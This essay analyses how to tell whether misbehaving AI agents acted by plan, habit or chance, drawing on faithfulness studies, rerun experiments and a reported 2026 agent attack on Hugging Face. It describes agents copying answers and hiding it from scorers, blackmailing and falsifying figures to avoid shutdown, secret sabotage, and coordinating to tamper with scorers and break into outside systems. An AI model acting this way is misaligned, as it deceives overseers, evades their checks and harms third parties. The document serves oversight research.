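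Concealment is the most alarming sign of a plan, but many agents delete temporary files out of habit, and one may delete the wrong file by chance. Training can also select for concealment even if no agent has considered the scorer. If the scorer detects only some forms of cheating, the model is rewarded for the forms it doesn't detect and learns those. Concealment is better evidence of a plan when it matches what a particular observer can see, as when an agent removes copied answers from the folder the scorer reads, leaves them in a folder only users open, and stops removing them when the scorer is off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the scorer but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. Nearly all the severe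 incidents with that model involved earlier versions of it.

A planned run may show none of these signs. An agent that decides to copy the answers and finds them in an unlocked file gives up nothing early on and meets no obstacle. If it doesn't expect anyone to object, it also has no reason to hide the copying.

### Whether a stated intention causes the action

The chain of thought does not by itself settle whether an agent had a plan. If an agent writes "I will copy the answers and delete the file" and then does so, the sentence may have caused the action, because a model continues from its own text. But the model may have been going to take the action anyway. It may also have been imitating stories. Its training text contains a lot of fiction in which machines scheme against their makers, and a test with a secret file and a threatened shutdown resembles such a story, so a line from a scheming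 machine becomes a likely continuation. Even so, if an agent writes down a scheme borrowed from a novel and the scheme then governs its actions, the agent has a plan by the definition used here.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested which sentences in a model's chain of thought affect whether it chooses blackmail. In their scenario, models can resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If the same idea came back, they removed it again until it stopped recurring, then checked how often the model still chose blackmail.

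Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and losing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that worked out how to carry out the blackmail had a larger effect. The line about survival was therefore probably not the motive, but the written plan did help to produce the action.

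### How faithfully reasoning text reflects what drives a model

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes the process that led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also requires it to disclose every critical cause. Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. When reinforcement learning had made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. A model can therefore learn a habit in training that its written reasoning almost never mentions.

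Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. Three automated ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so someone who reads only an agent's closing summary may miss most of the acknowledgments.

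Agents get much of their information from tools, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning text is less informative when information arrives that way. The study gave 15 open-weight models material that revealed a user's preferences, such as emails suggesting the user's political views, and then asked for an opinion. The material arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Among answers that followed the preference, every model's reasoning less often recorded the decision to do so when the material came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Reading the reasoning in the tool cases also gave the study's strongest monitor no detectable benefit. The test used a single prepared tool call and asked for opinions, so it differs from a long run of actions.

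Other experiments measure whether the model uses its chain of thought at all. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its activations, and had a second model predict it from the chain of thought alone. On easy recall questions, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the two predictions improved almost together for DeepSeek-R1, but a clear gap remained for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

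Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in a correct chain of thought and had the model continue from there. Google's Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning problems. A model trained to reason followed the planted errors less often overall. These results fit earlier findings, reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If that holds for agents, the absence of a written plan is better evidence against a complicated scheme than against a simple one.

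The newest measurements show that we can't assume a model's written reasoning becomes reliable whenever a problem is hard. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that reasoning was less faithful to the answer when the model was less certain, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80, and found no consistent link between faithfulness and whether the answer was correct. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier studies, because uncertainty differs from difficulty and the studies define faithfulness differently. Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with short answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that its results do not cover long agentic tasks like those in the recent incidents.

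Reading activations can reveal some of what the text omits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a written explanation and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the explanations showed signs 16 percent of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this. The explanations sometimes invent details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

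Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports internal evidence that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. That isn't yet evidence of a plan, because an agent can recognize it is breaking a rule without having decided beforehand to break it. The card also describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as denser and harder to interpret than earlier models'.

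### Combining several marks

Every mark of a plan also has innocent explanations, so a reader needs a way to weigh the marks together. A mark's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the agent had a plan, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent had none. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of a plan are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a set of flagged logs contains one planned run for every 100 unplanned ones, close to what the classifier in the earlier example produced. In one log, the agent deleted its copy of the answers just before the scorer started. If 40 percent of planned runs and 2 percent of unplanned runs contain such a deletion, its likelihood ratio is 20. The agent also wrote "the scorer should not see this". If that sentence occurs in 50 percent of planned runs and 5 percent of unplanned ones, its ratio is 10. Multiplying the two ratios assumes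 that the deletion and the sentence are independent within each group, so that the deletion doesn't make the sentence more likely.

The deletion and the sentence may well not be independent evidence, because models tend to write a reason for whatever they do. Suppose that among runs with the deletion, the sentence appears in 60 percent of the planned ones and 40 percent of the unplanned ones. Once the reader knows about the deletion, the sentence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

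| Evidence | Odds of a plan | Probability of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mark | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Deletion alone | 20 to 100 | 17% |
| Both marks, independent | 200 to 100 | 67% |
| Both marks, the sentence mostly following from the deletion | 30 to 100 | 23% |

The first row gives the odds before the reader checks for either mark. A reader who treats the marks as independent will conclude that the log probably shows a plan when it is probably a false alarm. Counting the deletion as further evidence is the same mistake if the classifier flagged the log because of the deletion.

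The starting odds matter just as much. At prior odds of 1 to 10, the two related marks would give a 75 percent probability of a plan. The absence of a mark is only weak evidence against a plan. A log without the deletion has a ratio of 0.60/0.98, or about 0.6, so a reader who started at 50 percent would still put the probability of a plan at 38 percent.

Nobody knows these ratios exactly. The figure for unplanned runs combines chance, trial and error, and habit. If training had made deletion routine in this kind of task, the ratio for deletion could fall to nearly 1. Developers can estimate the ratios by rerunning the task and changing its conditions.

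### Searches within plans and plans within searches

One run can contain both searching and planning, so each word should refer only to the part of the log it fits. Suppose an agent takes 33 actions while trying to repair a program.

| Actions | What the log shows | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | The agent edits the program, runs the tests and fails repeatedly | Trial and error |
| 15–16 | It lists the parent folder and opens the answer file | Chance or habit, which repeated runs could distinguish |
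| 17 | It writes that it will copy the answers and disguise them as calculated results | A plan begins |
| 18–29 | It tries six disguises until one passes the visible tests | Trial and error within the plan |
| 30–33 | It submits the disguised answers and deletes its working copy | The plan's final steps |

The word "plan" fits the run from action 17 onwards. The sentence at action 17 would be weak evidence alone, but the next 16 actions all follow from it. Applying the word to the whole run would suggest that the agent went looking for the answers, which the log doesn't support. But the run wasn't all trial and error, because the agent decided to deceive the scorer.

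In another run, the agent might write at action 3 that it will search every folder it can read for the expected answers, and it might then open 40 files to find the right one. This agent has a partial plan in Bratman's sense, with a goal, a method and details to fill in later. It decided to search and persisted in that decision, but found the right file by trial and error.

The difference matters when the developer decides what to fix. Locking the answer file would probably have prevented the deception in the first run, because the agent formed its plan only after reading the answers. In the second run, the agent would probably have gone on to the next folder if the file had been locked.

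## Experiments that separate chance, habit and plan

A log shows only one path through a run, but a developer can often rerun the agent from an earlier point. Suppose the developer restores the files and the conversation to just before a striking action and runs 200 continuations. If the agent repeats the action in two of them, its probability in that state is about 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.1 to 3.6 percent, and the original log most likely shows a chance event. If the agent repeats it in 150, the probability is about 75 percent, with an interval of about 68 to 81 percent, and the action reflects a stable disposition in that state.

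Anthropic reran one of the four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. After long testing, an unreleased research model had wrongly concluded that the internet it could reach was a replica, and it had attacked systems belonging to strangers. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. In reruns of the testing stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time. In reruns that started when it recognized the name and allowed up to ten further actions, it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. So the mistake was typical of the model in that situation and the decision to stop was mostly luck, though someone reading only the log could easily have thought the opposite.

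A model with a low chance of stopping at one point might still have stopped later. If every block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, about half the continuations would stop within 120 actions. If the model's decisions are strongly correlated, many would never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

### Finding where the probability rises

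The result of a rerun depends on where it starts. In the 33-action run described earlier, an agent comes across the answer file and copies from it. Suppose the developer starts 200 continuations from each of five points in that run and counts how many end with copied answers.

| Restart point | Continuations that end with copied answers |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | 2 of 200 |
| After 14 failed repair actions | 5 of 200 |
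| After listing the parent folder | 50 of 200 |
| After opening the answer file | 150 of 200 |
| After writing that it will copy the answers | 196 of 200 |

This agent seldom looks for the answers, but it usually copies them once it has seen them. A developer who restarted only from the beginning would therefore call the incident a fluke, while one who restarted only after the agent had opened the file would call it normal behaviour. The agent copies the answers in a quarter of continuations that start after it has listed the folder, but in only 2.5 percent of those that start from the point before, so it can have listed the folder in at most about a tenth of those earlier continuations.

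A run of 1,000 actions has too many restart points to test them all. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, suggests a binary search, which tests the midpoint and then repeatedly halves the section in which the probability of the behavior rises. At 200 continuations per restart point, this finds a single large jump in about ten restarts, using 2,000 continuations instead of 200,000.

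Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used a search of this kind on failed programming runs. They measured the agent's chance of success from successive points in each run, using an average of 331 continuations per run, and looked for the point where it fell. They also asked four AI models to read the logs and mark the first mistake. For one agent, with 47 failed runs, the chance of success did not fall at 67 percent of the marked steps they measured. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after an ordinary file search at step 6 directed the agent to the wrong part of the program.

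They studied failure rather than misconduct, but anyone searching a log for the moment when an agent decided to cheat faces the same difficulty, because an intention may become visible long after the step that made the outcome likely.

There may also be no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and in simulations the full search identified the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning text. They gave a model questions with a misleading hint and collected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted increasingly long portions of these into the same questions with the hint removed. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence.

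### Why a high count does not yet show a plan

An agent that copies the answers in 150 of 200 continuations may be forming a plan to cheat each time, but a learned habit could produce the same count. The restored conversation also contains everything the agent has done so far, and models tend to continue their earlier behavior.

Anthropic measured this tendency by rerunning the most serious of its four incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with and without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of continuations when the reminder was the last thing in the conversation, 55 percent when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and 40 percent when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A plan alone would not explain it well, because an agent that weighed the reminder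 against its goal should give it much the same weight three turns later.

Developers can test whether a written plan governs a model's actions by editing the plan, but an edit that leaves the actions unchanged is only weak evidence that the plan has no effect. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the blackmail rate hardly changed. Sentences with the same meaning that they had sampled from the model at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences may have had little effect on the model because it would never have generated them.

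### Changing what a planner would care about

A developer can separate habit from planning by changing the agent's circumstances and comparing how often the behavior occurs. Suppose the developer gives the scorer new test values and says so in the task description, but leaves the old answer file in place. An agent that copied answers in order to pass no longer has a reason to, while an agent with a habit of copying will probably continue. The developer can then restore the old values and give the folder containing the answer file an unfamiliar name. This should make little difference to a planner that can still find the answers, but it may disrupt a habit tied to the old name.

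Such comparisons need many runs when the action is rare. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000, a developer needs about 235,000 runs in each condition. Telling 20 percent from 40 percent takes only about 80 runs in each condition. A developer can therefore use far fewer runs by starting from a saved state in which the action is common, but the result then applies only to that state.

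Anthropic ran this kind of experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. In unedited reruns, the model engaged with the company's system about 69 percent of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was several years old left the rate at about 67 percent. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether access seemed to be permitted, and very little on evidence that the company was real.

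With Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, stronger evidence that it had reached the real internet raised the share of continuations in which it said so from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead with its plan about as often as before. It gave up its original route only after an explicit statement that the system was live and public.

Another useful change is to let the model stop. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every continuation within four turns of losing its original target. That is hard to reconcile with a settled aim of attacking outsiders.

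*Model Incrimination*, a study of six such cases, recommends forming hypotheses from the chain of thought, then testing them by changing the environment. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to clear many old errors before it could save its work, and in 13 percent of runs it bypassed the check instead. The investigators predicted that a model avoiding effort would do this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. When they asked the model what someone else should do in that position, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it had not misunderstood the task. Given a choice of how widely a reviewer would look, it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut than after doing the work. They conclude that the model was avoiding work, but found no substantial evidence that it was hiding anything. They add that the review test may have confused the model or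 made it suspicious.

### "Propensity Inference"

The UK AI Security Institute has run a much larger experiment of this kind. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments in which models had an opportunity to act on their own against norms or human intentions, which the paper calls unsanctioned behaviour. In one environment, the model selects workplace messages for a chief executive, and one of them recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

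They call six of the factors strategic because a planner should care about them:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The six non-strategic factors are instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label that marks the reasoning text.

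They estimated the effects with a logistic regression. If p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model is log(p/(1 − p)) = b + c_1(F_1) + … + c_12(F_12). The term b sets the starting level, F_i is the setting of factor i, and c_i(F_i) is the effect of that setting. Effects that add on this scale multiply the odds. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, and a rate of 50 percent to about 67 percent.

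In the UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal and a goal conflict had the largest effects among the strategic factors, each multiplying the odds by roughly 1.5. By that estimate, the two together would raise a 5 percent rate to about 10.6 percent. Among the non-strategic factors, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence had the largest effects.

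To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the regression's fit. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve it by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then contribute 60 units alone and 50 when added to the others. The average is 55 of the 100 units, so their share is 55 percent. For most models the strategic share was between 30 and 70 percent, and on average it was slightly over half. The institute acknowledges that a different choice of factors could have produced a different split. The result shows that incentives affect these models' behaviour, but it doesn't mean that half of their unsanctioned behaviour is planned.

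Whether the action would achieve anything had only a small effect, although this should matter to a planner more than almost anything else. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. They caution that their cues about whether the action would achieve anything were subtle, so the models may have missed them.

Strategic factors did not clearly matter more or less in more capable models. Sensitivity to goal conflict tended to rise with capability, but it varied a lot between models. Goal conflict had particularly large effects on the three Claude 4.5 models, especially in a test where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When there was a conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour, though the models may only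 have been cautious.

The design of such tests can also create an apparent motive. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first versions, so they changed the environments until some appeared. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model, each with a true misbehaviour rate of 1 percent, and runs each 100 times. The worst version will probably show at least three cases. If the researcher then removes the threat from that version and runs it another 100 times, the expected number of cases is one, and the threat will seem to have caused the rest. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

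Changing one factor at a time can also hide an effect. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson studied a task in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used the company's product to watch ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to investors in 65 percent of runs. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35 percent, and removing several motives together reduced it to about 3 percent. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate from 18 to 13 percent once other motives were gone.

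### A rate that depended on one tool

Researchers gave an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro a budget task in which deleting the agent itself was the most cost-effective option. In 3 of 100 runs, the agent falsified the figures it reported to the user. The researchers then added a passage from the instructions of a commercial browser agent, and the rate rose to 59 percent. The rate fell to 7 percent when they removed the tool for editing files, but was 63 percent when they removed all the tools.

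With 100 runs per condition, chance could easily explain the gap between 59 and 63 percent, but not the gap between 59 and 7. An agent with a lasting goal of avoiding deletion should falsify the figures whenever it can. The model did so about as often with no tools as with all of them, so it did not need the editing tool. The available tools seem to have changed how the model responded to the situation, not only what it could do.

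Other results from the same test look more like planning. The cheating rate fell from 59 to 3 percent when the agent no longer faced deletion, and to 7 percent when its analysis was only one input to the decision. But in some conditions, telling the agent that the user would check the spreadsheet later made it cheat more. Its reasoning text suggested that the remark had drawn its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet before the check.

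The agent may therefore have planned within individual runs, pursuing a goal it took from the prompt and the surroundings, without carrying that goal from one setting to another. The essay on warning shots cites a similar case, in which removing one instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent. Such instability is evidence against a lasting goal, but it also limits what a developer can conclude from a low rate, because an agent that falsifies figures in 7 percent of runs may do so in 63 percent after a small change to its software.

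### Threat to the model or harm to the world

Many tests of whether a model protects its goals combine two motives. For example, an agent that defends computer systems learns that it will become one that attacks them. If it sabotages the change, it may be protecting its own goal or the people whom the new agent would harm. One group of researchers separated these motives with a two-by-two test, varying whether the model's own goal was under threat and whether the change would harm others.

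When the change was harmful but the model's own goal was safe, all six models tested responded in at least 79 percent of runs, so a threat to the model was not necessary to produce a response. Claude Opus 4.6 responded in all 60 of its runs and objected openly in its report in 88 percent of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded about as often, but nearly always by secret sabotage, which can count as scheming even if the model is trying to prevent harm.

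The usual detector for such tests counts only secret actions. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rate of 12 percent, which made the model look nearly indifferent to the harm. Minimax-M3 had responded in 79 percent of runs, but the researchers almost dropped it because the detector found no secret actions in this condition.

The detector also reported violations that had not happened. The test started with an empty output file, and the detector counted the missing entries as a violation before the model had written anything. This error made OpenAI's o1 seem to misbehave 40 percentage points more often when it appeared that nobody was watching. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false alarms, and the gap disappeared when the researchers corrected the error. More runs would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. The researchers found both of the detector's mistakes by reading logs. Their replacement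 classifier agreed fully with hand labels on 35 other logs, but only one person had labelled them.

### A common violation with a disputed motive

Sometimes a behavior occurs too often to be chance, but people still disagree about the motive. In *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, Wainstock (2026) tested a currency-conversion agent from a course by Google and the data-science site Kaggle. The agent's instructions strictly prohibited it from doing arithmetic and told it to use a calculation tool. When the tool returned no number, Gemini 3 Pro calculated the result itself in 16 of 20 runs (80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 56 to 94 percent). Other models did so in 65 to 100 percent of runs.

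Wainstock argues that the model broke the rule knowingly and hid it. When it broke the rule, the model never warned the user that anything had gone wrong, and it sometimes credited the tool with the calculation. One chain of thought included the question, "How would the evaluator know I faked it?" But Wainstock selected such passages as illustrations and did not count how often they occurred.

The essay on warning shots lists this case among alarming behaviours with benign explanations, because clearer instructions eliminated it. The original instructions told the agent to stop if a tool reported an error, but this tool reported no error. In Wainstock's tests, an instruction to stop if any tool failed prevented all violations with one kind of broken tool and greatly reduced them with another. Wainstock replies that people can write such an instruction only after they know what will fail,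 and that the ban on arithmetic was never ambiguous.

The clearer instruction shows that the agent had no strong drive to produce a number regardless of the circumstances, but it does not explain why some answers credited the tool. Leaving out the tool's failure is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because the instructions asked for the fee, the remaining amount and the rate, and a routine answer in that format would not mention the tool. A better test would keep the instructions fixed and vary whether the user can see what the tool returned. If the agent credited the tool mainly when the user couldn't check, the concealment would depend on what an observer can see, which is one of the signs of planning described earlier.

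### When the experiment is impossible or misleading

A rerun requires the original model, conversation and environment. Developers often retire models, and they could not rerun one involved in the attack of July 2026. A different model is a poor substitute. When Anthropic ran nine models from the point where its research model had recognized a real company, Claude Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14 percent of continuations, the original model in 5.5 percent, and Claude Mythos 5 in under 1 percent. The other six never stopped.

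The environment may be just as hard to restore. A developer needs at least the full message history and a copy of the files, and outside services may have changed since the incident. Shen and colleagues repeated every recorded command and checked that the results matched, but this worked for only 74 percent of their runs. Anthropic had another Claude model invent the results of commands, which it warns may make the agent's behaviour unrepresentative. *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a placebo run, which restores the state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue. The developer can then compare an altered action with an unaltered one that went through the same process. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes two other replay methods whose developers report no measure of how faithfully they restored the state.

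Suspecting a test may also change how a model behaves. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that suspicion usually made Google's models act more safely, but sometimes made them misbehave because they thought they were supposed to pass a test of deception. Changing the experimental conditions can also change how often models suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a goal conflict raised the odds of Claude 4.5 models remarking that they might be in a test, and roughly doubled them in some cases. A difference in behavior between two conditions may therefore reflect how artificial each one looked.

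Aditya and Gerson compared runs in which Kimi K2.5 voiced such a suspicion with runs in which it didn't, and found nearly identical behaviour. This is reassuring about suspicion the model expresses, but Anthropic warns that a model that expresses none may still have a subtler awareness. If the model had the same suspicion in both groups but wrote it down in only one, its behaviour would also match.

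## Search, habit and plan in the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic could rerun its incidents because it still had the models. Before outside investigators arrived, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, so the investigators had to work out from the logs what the agents had been doing.

Two reports came out on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the logs they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI is the only source for what happened before 26 June and after 13 July.

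The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task names a weakness in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible because the named weakness can't be used that way. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

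OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they all fetched software from one shared store and could leave entries there for others to read. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used such an entry to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and by the afternoon hundreds of agents were working their way into the company's systems. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

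### A separate rate for each step

The rate of misbehaviour depends on which step one counts. OpenAI withheld the exact number of runs, so the first two rates below assume between 10,000 and 100,000 runs.

| Step | Agents | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a board | At least 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 runs | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000 |
| Using the main board | About 1,200 | 10,000 to 100,000 runs | 1 to 12% |
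| Joining the attack, among all users of the board | About 700 | About 1,200 | 58% |
| Joining the attack, among agents on the board hours before it began | Over 480 | 533 | Over 90% |
| Considering telling a human | 3 to 6 | About 1,300 logs | 0.2 to 0.5% |
| Telling a human | 0 | About 1,300 logs | 0% |

The first rate probably understates how inclined the agents were to start a board, because an agent that finds one already running has no reason to start another.

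Agents were much more likely to end up on the board if they had a task that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these tasks made up 198 of the benchmark's 898 but 93 percent of those discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent. One would expect this pattern from trial and error, which goes on longer when the intended route fails. The pattern would also fit a plan, since an agent that can solve its task has little reason to look for a way to cheat. It fits less well with a habit of seeking out other agents on every task.

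Most agents on the board joined the attack once it was under way. Their participation rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them confirmed that the company's servers would disclose data. The 58 percent figure is lower mainly because it includes agents that had stopped running before the attack was under way. A developer who had tested the same model a day earlier would have measured a much lower propensity to join.

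The 533 agents' decisions were also not independent, since they had all read about the same breakthrough on the same board. If their decisions had a correlation of 0.3, the lowest that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for repeated runs of a task, they would provide about as much information as three independent runs. The 90 percent figure accurately describes what happened on 11 July, but it is a weak basis for predicting what the next group of agents would do.

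### Boards before July

OpenAI's timeline contains several message boards, which makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through the software store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem reasoned that another agent might have the file it needed, and left a note asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store after heavy traffic from agents had crashed it, and the replacement erased every message. On 8 July, agents started two new boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first.

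If an experiment of this size had a 1 percent chance of producing a board by luck, three independent boards would be a one-in-a-million coincidence. A common cause is far more likely. The circumstances were similar each time, with impossible tasks, a shared store and persistent agents, and the model may also have acquired a habit during training.

OpenAI's evidence for the habit comes from an AI review of the chains of thought from past training, which found that training had rewarded agents for going out of bounds. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to read the original, copied it, and earned the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which its interface did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed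 to the research model.

OpenAI also trains its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised other channels, and training reinforced this too. On 8 August, before either report, Willison suspected it mattered that the behaviour arose while OpenAI was training a new model.

The evidence for a habit of setting up boards is weaker than the evidence for a habit of probing. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, and only the more serious kind, such as passing data to agents that were not supposed to have it, rose sharply. If rewards had simply strengthened a habit of messaging, the overall rate should have risen too. Training may instead have taught agents more useful things to do with a channel. A rise in successful misuse is also not enough to tell a stronger habit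 from greater skill, because either could cause it.

The founder's log shows little sign of habit either. METR reports that the agent first messaged other agents about seven hours after discovering that it could create entries in the store. In the meantime, it tested what else the entries could do and concluded that its task was impossible. It then wrote that other agents "may solve same or related tasks" and that it could leave messages for them. An agent with a strong habit of starting boards would probably have begun sooner. This one seems to have discovered by trial and error that it could create entries, and then worked out a use for them.

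Neither report gives the number of other agents that noticed the same opening and did nothing with it, but it could be large. The store's records for this period contain about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belong to the board. METR estimates, from a sample that an AI model chose, that over 90 percent of the other entries came from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks in other ways. With so many agents searching the same place, one was likely to find a way to leave messages.

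OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own figures make the combination look less rare. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to persist, and messages had been appearing in the store for two months.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Preliminary experiments showed that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the setting, which is evidence against a fixed goal that the model pursues in every setting. But a single agent was enough to start the board, and if 5 percent of 30,000 agents would misbehave, a hundredfold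 reduction would still leave 15.

### Assignments, handovers and risks taken for others

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder's budget was running low, so it sent the new agent a file of findings and handed over the work. The new agent became the most important early coordinator. It split the problem of passing an impossible task into three projects: swapping the target programs for easier ones, altering the records of what agents had done, and tampering with the scorer.

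While it was active, this coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents it chose often passed parts of the work on to others. METR picked 30 logs at random and found that 9 of the agents had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval for that share is wide, from about 15 to 49 percent, or roughly 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents. Even so, this work was a substantial part of what happened on the board.

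The board was less hierarchical than this suggests. By METR's keyword count, the agents used just over half of the messages to share information or ideas, more than a quarter to ask questions, and only about 5 percent to assign, plan, approve or stop work. Their coordination rules also worked unevenly. One agent announced that it would replace a missing shared file, counted down, and went ahead only when nobody objected. Another gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier step.

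The coordinator meets the definition of a planner used here because it wrote down a goal, divided it into steps, and assigned work based on those steps. It also treated the attack on Hugging Face as a means to that goal. It sent agents in to see whether the company's systems had any connection to the target programs, and seems to have stopped pursuing the attack when they found none. An agent that broke into systems out of habit would have had no reason to stop. The evidence is not conclusive, because the coordinator's log ends shortly afterwards and the coordinator may have run out of budget.

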